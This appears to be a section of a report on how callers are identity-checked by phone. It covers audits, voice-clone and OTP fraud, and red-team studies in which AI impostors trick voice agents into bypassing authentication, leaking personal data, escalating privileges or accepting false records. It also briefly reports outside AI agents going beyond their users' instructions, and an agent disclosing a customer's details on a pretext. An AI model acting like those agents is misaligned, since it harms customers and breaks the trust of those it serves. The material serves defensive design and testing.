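Misdirected payments are easier to trace than spoken disclosures. In the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Direct Deposit Changes by Social Security Administration 800-number Staff* (2025), auditors found suspect cases by looking for a missing payment between two changes of bank details. They could then draw a random sample and check whether the beneficiaries had authorised the first change. A spoken disclosure changes nothing in the record, so auditors have no such sequence to search for.

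Reviewing recordings is of limited use for detecting wrongful disclosures. A reviewer can hear whether the agent asked its security questions, but not whether the person who answered them was the customer. If reviewers check a random sample of calls and find no wrongful disclosures, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below roughly three divided by the number of calls checked. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would therefore have to check about 30,000 calls, find no errors, and know who was on each call. At Nutun's volume of 1.8 million calls a month, a rate of one wrongful disclosure in 100,000 calls would mean 18 a month.

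An organisation that discovers an improper disclosure by its phone agent may have to notify the person affected and a regulator, but the public will seldom hear of it. The US health department's public list of breaches includes only those that affect 500 or more people, so a clinic whose agent tells one patient's brother about her diagnosis would not appear there. The UK data protection regulator counts verbal disclosures in its breach statistics, but it does not separate those made by AI agents from those made by people.

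Incident registers cannot fill this gap, because they depend on what others have already published. Bureau of AI finds its cases through news feeds and warns that its records "reflect what has been disclosed, not everything that has happened". Its CreditNirvana entry rests on a single WIRED article. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, the entry on the 2024 call centre breach is likewise based on press articles and Resecurity's own post. Registers compiled this way will mostly record large leaks of call recordings and will include very few calls in which a single fact was disclosed to one person.

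Wrongful refusals are easier to find, because the person refused knows and is angry. Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in Alaska, told AARP that she tried to give SSA her new bank details in 2025 after her old account closed and her payments stopped. She could not reach a person by phone, and the online portal locked her out because it did not recognise her middle initial. The nearest office that could help was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away, and it took a senator's staff to solve the problem. An agency that judged its identity checks by complaints would conclude that they were too strict, because it would hear from people like Taylor but not from callers who had wrongly got through.

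## Audits and tests of identity checks by phone

Human staff were reading customers' records to impostors over the phone long before voice agents were introduced, so a voice agent should be judged against human performance. Ordinary call records seldom reveal a wrongful disclosure, so the best evidence comes from investigators who ran sting operations, researchers who placed test calls, and auditors who listened to recordings.

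### Impostors who rang banks and phone companies

In 2001 the US Federal Trade Commission ran a sting on information brokers who sold bank balances. An investigator told the brokers that she wanted to check on her fiancé's finances. The fiancé did not exist, but a cooperating bank had opened an account in his name. Callers posing as him got the balance from the bank, and the brokers sold it to the investigator. The Commission found about 200 firms that advertised similar searches and sued three brokers.

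Phone companies had the same weakness. In 2006 it emerged that investigators looking for the source of boardroom leaks at Hewlett-Packard, on the company's behalf, had used pretexting to obtain the phone records of directors and journalists. AT&T told one director, Tom Perkins, that the impostor had identified himself with Perkins's phone number and the last four digits of his Social Security number. The 1999 ban on pretexting protected only financial information, and Congress passed a separate law for phone records within months of the Hewlett-Packard revelations.

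Neither case gives a failure rate, because a broker who is refused can ring again and reach another clerk. Kevin Lee and colleagues at Princeton University measured a failure rate in a study published in 2020. They opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten at each of five US mobile carriers, and had research assistants ring up and ask to move each number to a new SIM card. The assistants knew only what an attacker could plausibly have found out. The carriers agreed to 39 of the 50 requests, including all 30 made to AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon.

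Staff at the two smaller carriers, Tracfone and US Mobile, made nine of these changes although the caller had passed no checks. One AT&T employee let the caller guess a date on the account and indicated whether each guess was closer. The simulated bank agents that Meyer and colleagues tested made a similar mistake by revealing which detail was wrong. The rate may be lower elsewhere, because prepaid accounts hold less information about their owners than contract accounts do and so give staff less to ask about.

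### Skipped questions at the tax and benefits agencies

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, listened to 180 recorded calls to the agency's main helpline for a 2010 audit. Staff failed to authenticate 29 callers properly, or 16 percent. Accounting Today's *IRS divulges personal taxpayer information* reports that eight employees did not ask all five required questions, nine left out two extra questions that the situation called for, and 12 made other errors. Two previous audits had found similar lapses, according to TaxProf Blog.

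*Toll-Free Account Assistance to Taxpayers Is Professional and Timely*, a 2005 TIGTA report, reports 69 percent accuracy on the extra questions for high-risk calls. ExecutiveGov reports that staff at the IRS's e-help desk skipped required steps in nearly 27 percent of calls in fiscal year 2010.

The most recent of these audits, by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, also found the highest rate of improper verification. The auditors randomly sampled 225 calls from October 2024 in which staff had recorded a change of bank details. They listened to each call while watching the screens the employee had used. Staff had not properly verified 77 of the callers, or 34 percent. At that rate, about 25,600 callers were not properly verified across all 74,916 changes that month.

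Most of these callers were probably who they said they were. The auditors found no sign that any of the 77 changes was unauthorised. But with a sample that small, they could have missed fraud in up to about 4 percent of badly verified changes, which would be about 1,000 people in a single month. The 34 percent therefore measures how often staff skipped a safeguard, which was much more often than they served impostors.

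A second SSA sample comes closer to that rate. The auditors drew 200 of the 3,109 missing-payment cases from late 2023 and found that fraudsters had probably redirected payments in 82 of them. They estimated that this had happened to about 1,200 people in three months, at a cost of $2.2 million. If staff made about 75,000 changes a month in 2023, as they did in October 2024, roughly one change in 200 was unauthorised. This estimate is crude, and it counts only victims who reported a missing payment and had the account changed again.

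A caller had SSA change a Nebraska beneficiary's bank details and change her address to one in North Carolina. SSA's letter about the new account went there, so she learned of the fraud only when her $1,084 payment did not arrive. In another case, SSA put a fraud alert and a block on a man's record after someone redirected his pension, but someone redirected it again seven months later.

The auditors could not tell whether staff had skipped the questions in these cases or the impostors had known the answers. SSA kept recordings for only 60 days at the time and had no other evidence of what employees had asked. Its current phone system typically keeps recordings for six months. The difference matters for voice agents because a verification gate would prevent an agent from skipping a question but would not stop an impostor who knew the answers.

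### Impostors on the tax lines

Accountants and other tax practitioners can request transcripts of their clients' returns through a dedicated IRS phone line. Fraudsters posed as practitioners on this line and used the information they obtained to file false returns. Between August 2023 and April 2024 they filed 4,828, claiming nearly $462 million in refunds, according to TIGTA's *Actions Were Not Taken to Timely Strengthen Practitioner Priority Service Telephone Line* (2024). The IRS stopped most of these refunds but paid out on 574 returns, losing more than $47 million.

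Parts of the IRS had noticed the scheme as early as August 2021. The agency added a stronger check only in April 2024, when staff gained access to an online identity system that let them confirm, during the call, that the mailbox receiving the transcripts belonged to the practitioner. It first had to consult labour relations and train employees. With a voice agent, the IRS could probably have made such a change in days, and it would have applied to every call at once. A mistake in the agent's program would also affect every call, whereas a careless clerk affects only the callers that clerk handles.

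A similar fraud used two IRS lines that serve businesses and practitioners. TIGTA's *Authenticating Callers’ Identity on Business and Practitioner Telephone Lines* (2025) describes more than $93 million in fraudulent refund cheques in the names of 20 businesses. Investigators had most of the cheques stopped, but at least $2.7 million was lost. Employees had often recorded the fraudsters' first requests in the account notes, but colleagues who took later calls did not read those notes and released the information.

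Software has an advantage here because it can check the notes for warnings before every disclosure without noticeably lengthening the wait. However, the warnings have to reach the verification gate, not just the agent's instructions.

Callers to human call centres can also overhear staff talking to other people, which does not happen with voice agents. In 48 of the 180 calls in the 2010 audit, the auditors could hear IRS staff talking to other callers in the background. Taxpayers who called may therefore have overheard parts of other people's cases.

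Recent audits have examined other aspects of phone service. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) covers 200 calls from early 2025. Fourteen callers received inaccurate information and 22 were cut off or never transferred, but the published findings include no rate for identity checks. IRS staff answered more than 28 million calls in fiscal year 2025, so even a very low rate of disclosure to impostors would affect thousands of people.

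### Why right answers stopped being proof

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed knowledge-based verification at six agencies after the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax exposed about 145.5 million Social Security numbers. Agencies had been asking applicants questions drawn from credit files, and GAO's *Data Protection* (2019) warns that thieves could use stolen data to answer them. GAO studied online services and did not measure how often impostors got through. The reasoning applies equally to phone calls, where agencies ask the same kind of question, as Route Fifty's *GAO* (2019) notes.

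Two of the six agencies had already dropped the method for the services GAO examined. The agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, objected that the alternatives were not feasible for the people it serves. GAO disagreed, though it acknowledged that some applicants have no mobile phone to verify. GAO has since closed all its recommendations as implemented, but for most of the agencies that meant only producing a plan to phase the questions out.

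In 2025, SSA estimated that about 40 percent of direct deposit fraud involved someone calling the agency. It described identifying questions as "no longer enough to prevent fraud" in a statement that Tri-County News reprinted as *Correcting the Record about Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services*. SSA OIG had already interviewed 33 beneficiaries in 2012 and confirmed that callers were making unauthorised changes.

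From April 2025, the US Social Security Administration (SSA) asked for stronger proof of identity before changing bank details. That summer it said the code from a person's online account was optional, but Nextgov/FCW's *SSA said it removed strict ID requirements on its phone line* (2025) reports that internal instructions still required the code for these changes. Tighter checks are harder to justify for other calls, such as benefit claims, where SSA found almost no fraud, according to figures obtained by Nextgov/FCW (2025).

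### Cloned voices at Lloyds, Centrelink and other phone lines

Voiceprints were meant to replace security questions. Customers enrolled by speaking for a short while, and several banks had them repeat the phrase "my voice is my password".

In a 2017 BBC test, the reporter Dan Simmons enrolled in HSBC's voice identity check, and his non-identical twin got into the account on the eighth attempt by imitating his voice. The twin could hear the balance and recent transactions but could not withdraw money.

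Journalists have used AI clones of their own voices to pass phone identity checks at banks and a government agency. In February 2023, Joseph Cox made a clone with a free service from five minutes of recorded speech. He used it to access his account at Lloyds Bank, where he obtained his balances and a list of recent transactions and transfers, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. A month later, a Guardian journalist in Australia did the same at Centrelink, the benefits agency, using a customer reference number and a clone made from four minutes of audio. In November 2024, the BBC reporter Shari Vahl used a cloned voice to access her own accounts at Santander and Halifax.

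Each of these tests involved one person and one account, usually their own, and journalists tend not to publish failures. Peer-reviewed work provides success rates. In 2023, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published tests of synthetic speech they had altered to get past software that detects fakes. Against Amazon Connect, a widely used call-centre product, they succeeded in 10 percent of single four-second attempts and in more than 40 percent of attacks lasting under 30 seconds. Against some weaker systems, they reached 99 percent within six attempts. The number of attempts a phone line allows therefore matters nearly as much as the quality of the matching software.

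These results are now dated, and the cloning tools of 2023 are crude by current standards. Human listeners are a weak fallback. In a 2025 study, Sarah Barrington and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found that people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80 percent of the time.

The industry has partly moved away from identifying callers by voice. Microsoft scheduled its cloud speaker recognition service for retirement in September 2025, and Amazon scheduled the voice identification feature in Amazon Connect for retirement in May 2026. Voice cloning was not necessarily the reason. NIST ruled out voice comparison in its 2025 guidelines. No public count shows how many banks still use voiceprints, but some clearly did in mid-2025, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that it was "crazy" to keep accepting them.

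### Voice as one signal among several

Banks and suppliers consistently respond to these tests by saying that voice is only one of several checks. Brett Beranek of Nuance, a supplier of voice biometrics, told Biometric Update that organisations should combine voice with other signals, such as the caller's surroundings and technical traces of the call, and use software to assess the risk of each interaction. In 2021, HSBC credited its voice system with stopping about £249 million of attempted fraud in a year. That figure is the bank's own and predates cheap voice cloning, but a voice check plausibly stops the many fraudsters who do not clone anyone's voice.

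Multiple identity checks help most when they fail independently. If each of three checks stops nine impostors in ten and their failures are unrelated, one impostor in 1,000 passes all three. But if an impostor has a stolen file, such as a leaked call recording, that contains the customer's birth date, account number and voice, they may pass all three, and the second and third checks add almost no protection.

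Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* that if a bank trains its voice authentication, transaction scoring and anomaly detection on the same historical data, all three are likely to miss the same new kind of fraud. They recommend that banks treat disagreement between systems as a reason to slow down and bring in a person. The argument is reasonable but untested on phone calls. Their evidence is mostly an analogy with the property company Zillow, whose pricing models failed together in 2021.

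None of the checks the journalists tested relied on voice alone. Cox also gave his date of birth, and the Guardian's journalist gave the reference number, but a determined impostor can find out both. The tests provide less evidence about signals such as an unfamiliar handset or an unusual location, because a journalist calling about their own account would often look normal on both.

The timing of the extra layers is a more serious problem. Banks commonly save their strictest checks for payments, and they could fairly say that none of these journalists would have got far in stealing money. But a bank that adds strong checks only at the payment stage has already read out the account holder's balance and transactions. Those details bring a thief closer to the money, and they may be all that an abusive former partner wants from the call.

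### The calling number

The caller's end of the line supplies the number that appears when a phone rings. Businesses legitimately set it so that calls from hundreds of desks all show the main switchboard's number. Fraudsters set it to show a number that is not theirs, which is called spoofing.

American carriers now attach a digital signature to many calls. At the highest of three levels, the originating carrier vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the calling number. The FCC required large carriers to adopt the system by the end of June 2021. The signature can still get lost when a call crosses older, non-internet equipment. A bank's software can read the level and give less weight to an unsigned call.

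Even a perfect caller ID signature would identify only the phone line, so the number is best used as a warning sign and to choose which record to check the caller against. An agent should not greet the caller by the name on that record, because that would confirm to a stranger whose number it is.

Calling the customer back on the number on file is a stronger check than caller ID, because spoofing changes the number the recipient sees but does not divert calls. A callback fails if someone has had the number moved to another SIM card, as the Princeton callers did, or if an impostor has already changed the number on file.

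### One-time codes

A one-time code shows that the caller can read messages sent to a particular phone, or is talking to someone who can. In 2024 three men in Britain pleaded guilty over OTP.Agency, a website that charged subscribers for help in getting bank customers to reveal their codes. The National Crime Agency said the site had been used to target more than 12,500 people in about 18 months.

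Victims usually believe they are preventing a fraud. The caller claims to be from the bank, describes a suspicious payment, and says the code will cancel it. The displayed number may be the bank's own, and the code arrives when the caller said it would, which makes the story more convincing. Victims have little time to think because the payment is supposedly about to go through.

Banks have made it easier for fraudsters to get codes from customers by asking for codes themselves. A text message may warn the customer never to tell anyone the code, while the bank's genuine phone line asks the customer to read it out. An organisation that uses voice agents could publicise a simple rule that customers type codes into the keypad on calls they have made, and that it never rings them to ask for one. The text message can also say what the code is for, such as "to hear your balance by phone", so that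 a customer who has been told the code will cancel a payment has a chance to notice the discrepancy.

### What each check proves and whom it shuts out

Identity checks that are hard for impostors to pass tend to be hard for some honest callers too. Checks also differ in what callers have to say aloud where other people may hear them.

| Check | What passing it shows | What the caller says aloud | Who may be shut out |
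|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date, Social Security number | The caller knows facts that many breaches have exposed | The facts, unless keyed in | People with memory problems |
| Amount of a recent bill or payment | The caller has seen the bill or the account | The amount, unless keyed in | People who have lost or cannot read their post |
| Calling number | The call appears to come from a known line | Nothing | Anyone using a borrowed, new or workplace phone |
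| Voiceprint | The caller sounds like the customer | A set phrase or ordinary speech | People whose voice has changed, some with speech impairments |
| One-time code by text | The caller can read that phone's messages, or has persuaded someone who can | The code, unless keyed in | People without a mobile or a signal |
| Call back to the number on file | The person answering has that phone line | Nothing at this step | People who have moved or are away from that phone |
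| Code or approval from an online account | The caller can log in as the customer | A single-use code, or nothing | People without internet access or an account |

Birth dates are the worst check overall because they prove little and callers often have to say them aloud. Approval in the bank's app is the strongest check for most customers because it relies on the app's login and doesn't require them to say anything. However, a fraudster can persuade a customer to tap "approve", just as they can persuade one to reveal a code. For people without the app, a call back combined with a PIN entered on the keypad is probably the best check available by phone alone.

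None of the seven checks shows whether the caller is alone or free to speak, so a person under pressure from someone in the same room will pass all of them.

### Callers that are AI agents

All these checks rest on the assumption that the customer is the one talking. In October 2026, American banks said that a similar assumption was becoming less reliable on their websites. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, describes how outside AI agents were operating in customers' accounts without the banks having vetted them. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, many customers had given an agent their username and password, against their bank's terms of service.

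JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said within a week that outside AI agents may not move money. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) also reports that Schwab was blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, dozens of times a week. The banks still let authorised connectors read balances. These are links that a bank has approved and can restrict or cut off, so it knows when software is asking and for whom. Citi, PNC and Citizens hold customers liable for what their agents do, according to *AI Agent Liability* (2026) by the business blogger Inteligencia.

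These rules concern online accounts, and it is much less clear what applies by phone. InternetUA's *Дзвінки в кол-центри і самовільні перекази* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Axios report, mentions that banks had also found AI agents contacting their call centres. It does not say what the agents asked for or whether staff helped them. No large bank appears to have published a rule on whether its phone line accepts an AI calling on a customer's behalf.

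An AI agent can phone a bank on a customer's behalf. PYMNTS reports that Grok Bot can work through a phone menu and wait on hold, and that it calls from temporary numbers. The number will therefore not match the one on the customer's record. A voiceprint check should also reject the call, unless the agent uses a clone of the customer's voice, in which case the bank cannot tell the call from an attack. By contrast, an agent that has been given the customer's details will answer knowledge questions correctly, and the customer can pass it a one-time code within seconds.

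A machine that answers a security question correctly shows that it has the customer's secrets, but not that the customer wanted it to make this particular request. According to InternetUA, some agents working in online accounts had gone beyond their users' instructions. An agent told to dispute one charge might request six months of transactions because they could be useful, and the bank's agent would have no reason to find that odd.

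Grok Bot gives its subscribers live transcripts, so a balance that the bank's agent reads out also becomes text on the system of a company the bank has no contract with. That copy remains even if the bank deletes its own recording.

Refusing every synthetic voice would hurt people who cannot speak clearly and use software to talk for them, even though it would be the simplest policy. US relay services are an older precedent for callers who need an intermediary. An operator reads aloud what a deaf or speech-impaired customer types and types back the reply. Disability rules require businesses to accept these calls as they would any other, and FCC rules forbid the operator from disclosing what was said. Commercial AI callers have no equivalent duty of confidentiality and are bound only by their company's terms.

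A design based on the connector could work by phone. When a caller says it is an AI, the bank's agent could send a request to the customer's app that names the caller and the exact information it wants, such as "the balance of your current account", and say nothing about the account until the customer approves. This would not catch an AI that claims to be the customer, but it would give honest AI callers a reason to identify themselves, which they don't have if the bank simply ends the call when they do. According to PYMNTS, Bank of America is already writing liability rules with agent developers, and those rules could require the developers' agents to say on every call that they are AI.

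## Experiments with deceptive callers against voice agents

Researchers have begun to test voice agents by having another AI system call them and lie. The customers in these tests are invented, so a disclosure harms nobody. The researchers also know that every caller is an impostor, while auditors who listen to recordings of real calls can rarely be sure whether a caller is one. The most detailed such study is *Aegis*, which researchers at Fordham University and IBM published in February 2026.

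### Seven models and an automated impostor

The researchers simulated a bank's call centre, a company's IT support desk and a freight company's dispatch line, each with its own database. They ran the voice agents on seven models that process audio directly: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, three versions of Google's Gemini, and two Qwen models from Alibaba that anyone can download.

GPT-4o also played the caller, through a synthetic voice. It received a goal and one of five personas: an impatient customer, a friendly manipulator, a technical expert, a confused elderly person, or someone who claimed to work for the organisation. It adapted each remark to the agent's last reply. A call lasted at most ten exchanges. Software then transcribed the call, and GPT-4o judged whether the caller had succeeded.

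The callers had five goals. Authentication bypass meant getting the agent to reveal protected information or take a protected action without passing the identity check. Privacy leakage meant getting personal details such as an address or birth date. Privilege escalation meant getting more than policy allows, such as an excessive credit limit. In data poisoning, the caller got the agent to accept false information that could affect later decisions, and in resource abuse, the caller got it to do unrelated work such as homework.

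The researchers tried every goal under two arrangements. With direct access, the agent could read the customer records itself. With query-only access, it could only send requests to a program in front of the database and see what the program returned. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| Goal | Automated caller, direct access | Automated caller, query-only access | Human callers, direct access |
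|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | 9.2–18.0% | 0% | 13.6–22.0% |
| Privacy leakage | 13.6–27.8% | 0% | 9.8–30.2% |
| Privilege escalation | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% | 7.2–26.8% |
| Data poisoning | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% | 3.2–19.2% |
| Resource abuse | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% | 37.0–73.6% |

For every goal except bypass, the automated caller already had a customer's phone number, security answer and last four Social Security digits, and had instructions to authenticate first. The leakage rate therefore measures how often an impostor who has passed the check can collect more personal details. Those details could help the impostor pass another organisation's check.

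### Why direct access lets callers in

An identity check compares what the caller says with what the bank has on file. If the language model makes the comparison, an instruction is the only safeguard against revealing the correct answer. The model's response depends on both that instruction and everything the caller has said since, which may include a believable reason to make an exception. A sympathetic hint or a correction of a slightly wrong answer may give the caller enough information, even if the model doesn't abandon the rule.

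With query-only access, the agent passes the caller's answer to a program that stores the correct answer and reports whether the two match. A caller can still convince the model of false claims, but the model doesn't have the correct answer to reveal, and convincing the model doesn't change the result of the program's check.

The functions available to the bank agent explain its zero for privacy leakage. They return balances, transactions and confirmations, but not addresses or birth dates, which are among the details the judge counted as leaks. The result supports the design but is weak evidence of whether the models themselves had become less likely to reveal private information.

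Query-only access did not stop privilege escalation, because an agent that handles requests for a higher credit limit has to be able to submit them. *Aegis* concludes that access restrictions alone cannot deal with attacks that exploit a model's tendency to comply. That may be too pessimistic, because the bank's credit-limit function, according to the notes on it, may approve requests automatically in a special mode for attack tests. A real bank's program could check each request against the customer's income and a fixed cap, and refuse it even if the model had agreed to it.

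Data poisoning became slightly more common under query-only access for five of the seven models, rising from 4.8 to 8.4 percent for GPT-4o. Poisoned data can lead to a disclosure later. For example, if a caller gets the agent to note that a customer's brother may discuss the account, the next agent to open the record may rely on that note.

### How much the zeros prove

Ten attempts with each of five personas make 50 calls per model for each goal. If all 50 attacks fail, the upper limit on the success rate at 95 percent confidence is about three divided by the number of calls, or 6 percent, as with a clean sample of recorded calls. At a true success rate of 6 percent, all 50 attacks would fail about one time in 20. A bank that received 1,000 such calls a month could therefore let in up to 60 impostors.

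Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. A model with a true bypass rate of 9.2 percent would have less than a 1 percent chance of completing 50 calls without a failure, and all seven models did so.

Each model may not have received 50 calls per goal. With 50 calls, each success adds two percentage points, so GPT-4o's reported bypass rate of 10.4 percent would require 5.2 successful calls. Of the seven bypass rates under direct access, only Qwen2 Audio's 18.0 percent is possible with 50 calls. All seven would fit 250 calls, but *Aegis* gives 250 as each model's total for all five goals. If there were 250 calls per goal, a result of zero would rule out a rate above 1.2 percent. Even then, Qwen2 Audio's leakage rate of 27.8 percent would require 69.5 successes. The researchers may have averaged several sets of calls without saying so.

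The study also gives two different figures for the highest bypass rate under direct access: 20.8 percent in the text and 18.0 percent in the main results table. The higher figure appears in a separate test in which another model, Grok-4.1, played the caller, so it may be in the text by mistake.

The contrast between the two arrangements still holds, because it is large and consistent across models, but this makes the ranking of models less reliable. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro at 9.2 percent and Qwen2 Audio at 18.0 percent could easily be chance with 50 calls each, though probably not with 250.

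Two features of the set-up affect how far the results apply elsewhere. The bank agent's instructions barred it from refusing help or sending customers to another channel, which may have made it easier to manipulate than a real bank's agent. GPT-4o was the attacker, the judge and one of the targets, and the study does not report checking its verdicts against human ones.

The bypass figure of zero also excludes callers who know the security answer, and no verification gate can stop them. The bank agent asked only for a phone number and the answer to a security question, such as a pet's name or the city of birth, and a former partner would probably know both.

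### People as attackers

The researchers also had three people try the same attacks, with the same ten-turn limit. They beat the automated caller at authentication bypass on all seven models, by 3.2 to 5.2 percentage points. They did better than it at privacy leakage on four models and worse on three.

*Aegis* attributes the difference to people's skill at improvising around identity questions. That is plausible, but with only three participants, one unusually skilled liar could account for much of the difference. The researchers acknowledge that the test was small but do not say how many calls each person made. The human callers also faced only agents with direct access, so none of them tried to get past the arrangement that scored zero.

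Fraudsters can also call back. If an agent gives in on 9.2 percent of calls and each call is independent, an impostor who calls ten times has a 62 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A rate that looks tolerable for a single call is therefore much less tolerable for repeated calls, unless the bank counts failed attempts across calls.

### Urgency, rapport and claimed authority

The automated caller's persona made little difference in *Aegis*. Impatience and claims to be an insider helped with privilege escalation, and friendliness helped with privacy leakage, but only by a few percentage points on average. When the caller could switch personas during a call, bypass rates were 8.4 to 19.2 percent, close to the original range. Using a male rather than a female voice changed the bypass rate by no more than 1.6 points for any model.

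All seven of those models were old by late 2026. The eleven bank agents that Meyer and colleagues tested in July 2026 ran partly on newer models and were good at resisting claims of authority. They passed every call with the branch-manager story, 32 of 33 calls in which the caller pressured them while posing as a bank employee, and 29 of 33 in which the caller claimed to have already been verified by the bank.

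Persistence worked much better for deceptive callers than claiming authority. The agents handled only 11 of 33 calls correctly when the caller probed for a name or address on file, and 11 of 33 when the caller repeatedly failed verification and tried again.

Impatient callers also got agents to break a different kind of rule, which required them to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. The agents followed this order in 13 of 33 calls when an impatient caller tried to skip the offer, and in only 1 of 33 when the caller flatly demanded a replacement without a freeze. Each set of 33 calls is a single script run three times on each of eleven agents, so the rates could change a good deal with different wording. Models may treat a flat ban, such as "never share details before verification", as firmer than a step in a procedure, which can look like a delay to an angry customer.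 If so, a bank should be wary of treating the identity check as just another step in the agent's instructions.

Claims of authority can still succeed where safeguards are weaker. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, includes a case in which a text-based customer service agent running on GPT-5.2 received a message from someone claiming to be a billing specialist preparing for an audit. Without authenticating the sender, the agent disclosed a customer's email address, phone number and postal address. This single example gives no failure rate, but it shows that an ordinary office pretext can still work on a fairly recent model.

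Sometimes the real customer is under pressure, for instance from a fraudster coaching them on another phone or standing beside them. Such a customer passes every identity check, and the only warning may be how they sound. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested this with four commercial speech-to-speech systems. Each system played a bank officer confirming an $8,400 transfer, and a synthetic caller authorised it in either a calm or a frightened voice. The systems approved the calm request in all 20 runs and the frightened one in 19 of 20.

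Three of the four systems reliably detected fear in the caller's voice when the researchers asked about it directly, but they did not act on it. The researchers then told the systems not to rely on the words alone if the voice suggested coercion. With this instruction, the systems referred the frightened caller to staff in 15 of 20 runs, but they also failed to approve the calm caller in four of 20. These figures are rough because each is based on only five runs per system.

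A bank that uses a cascade, in which the language model receives only a transcript, would need separate software to analyse the voice, or would have to ask every caller whether they can speak freely. The test was about payments, but a frightened customer could also be reading out security answers so that someone else can hear the balance.

### The same request in speech and in text

No published test appears to have compared how the same agent handles the same impostor by phone and by chat. The closest is *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on matching requests in text and speech. In one task, the user included a credential, such as an account number or a password-like key, and asked the model to repeat, format, check or save it. The correct response was to avoid restating the credential.

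Google's Gemini 3 Pro restated the credential in 23.9 percent of text cases, 77.7 percent of clean speech cases, and 81.2 percent of speech cases with varied voices and background noise. Gemini 3 Flash went from 68.5 percent in text to about 90 percent in speech. Five versions of models from other developers restated credentials slightly less often in speech than in text. The models refused plainly harmful requests about equally often in speech and text.

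The user already knew the credential, so the task does not show whether a model would withhold it from an impostor. It is closer to a read-back, where the risk is that a bystander overhears the credential or a recording captures it. The Gemini results do show that a model that is careful in text may be less careful on the phone, so a bank has to test it in speech.

The most recent tests of deception against the newest models use text. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants, which act for a customer instead of for a bank. An attacker posing as someone such as a relative or an official messaged the assistant and tried to get money or sensitive information. On the 160 Chinese-language tasks, the attacks succeeded in 16.9 percent of cases against OpenAI's GPT-6 and 84.3 percent against the small open model Qwen3-8B, with the other nine models in between. These rates do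 not apply directly to a bank's phone line, because an assistant with access to someone's money is a different target, but they show that newer models can still fall for a convincing lie.

In the same study, adding a safety prompt cut the attacker's success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1 to 0.6 percent, or from 29 tasks to one. But when the attacker combined the deception with text written to look like commands to the model, the success rate with the safety prompt was 45.0 percent. Instructions can evidently do a great deal against lying alone, but a bank cannot assume that callers will use no other method.

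The models also seldom used their tools to check what the attacker said. Even with the safety prompt, no model made more than a third of the checks available to it. This is a good reason to have a program require the identity check instead of leaving the model to decide when one is needed.

A model can also resist deception by refusing too much. In *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion test that added forged images, documents and websites, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in only 7.1 percent of cases, the lowest rate of seven models, but it also refused 32.1 percent of legitimate requests. A phone agent that refused at that rate would turn away almost one honest caller in three. *Aegis* does not report how its query-only agents treated honest callers, so its zeros cannot be weighed against a rate of wrongful refusals.

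### Two versions of a bank's lookup tool

Suppose Grace Okoro was born in Leeds, and her bank has "Leeds" on file as her security answer. An impostor who knows her phone number calls and guesses "Bradford". The bank could give its voice agent one of two lookup tools.

| Point in the call | Tool that returns the full record | Tool that returns match or no match |
|---|---|---|
| The caller gives the phone number and says "Bradford" | The model receives Grace's name, address, birth date, balance and "Leeds" | The model receives "no match" |
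| The caller asks for a hint | The model has the answer and an instruction to withhold it | The model does not have the answer |
| Grace herself rings, says "Leeds" and asks for her balance | The model already has the balance and everything else | The program issues a token, and a separate request returns the balance alone |

With the full-record tool, whether the impostor learns anything useful depends on how the model responds to the request for a hint. It might reply that Bradford is close, leaving the impostor only a few cities to try. With the match-only tool, the model might be just as likely to offer a hint, but the hint would be a guess.

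The match-only tool has to return one result for all of the caller's answers, so that the agent cannot reveal which one was wrong. The program also has to count failed attempts per account, not just per call. The bank agent in *Aegis* ends a call after two failed attempts, but an impostor with a list of 20 likely cities could try them all in ten calls.

Limiting what the tool returns still matters after the caller has passed the check. In the *DTap* case, a lookup for an address also returned the customer's phone number and email, and the agent passed on all three. A request for a balance should return only the balance.

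The match-only tool is more likely to reject correct answers. A model with access to the correct answer, "Leeds", will accept "Leeds, in Yorkshire", or "leads" if the speech recogniser spells it that way. A simple program would reject both. Engineers can have it ignore extra words and accept common misspellings, but callers with strong accents or speech impairments are still more likely to fail. The bank needs another option for them, such as keypad entry or speaking to a person.

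This design no longer looks unusual. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), the successor to Meyer and colleagues' test, is set at an energy company. Its tool code blocks access to customer records until the caller is verified, and the agents usually complied with this restriction.

### When speech recognition inserts a private word

A verification gate controls what the model can look up, but private facts can also reach the agent through its speech recogniser. Recognisers often get unusual names wrong, so engineers give them background text, called context, with words the speaker is likely to use. *When Helpful Context Leaks* (Züfle and Niehues, 2026) showed that a recogniser can output a word from this context when the speaker said something that sounds similar. In the paper's example, the speaker says "Texas" and the transcript reads "Nexus", the name of a confidential project mentioned in the context.

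They built 679 such pairs from three collections of English recordings: read sentences, European Parliament speeches and conference talks. In each pair, the context contains a word that differs by one or two speech sounds from a word spoken in the recording. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, and defined the leakage rate as the share of spoken target words that the model replaced with the word from the context.

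Models trained to use context did not leak when given none. They leaked once the context contained the similar word, and more often when that word was in a full sentence. Adding more sentences made little difference. The leakage rate rose substantially when the researchers also trained the model on recordings of the confidential word, and again when the context sentence closely resembled what the speaker was saying.

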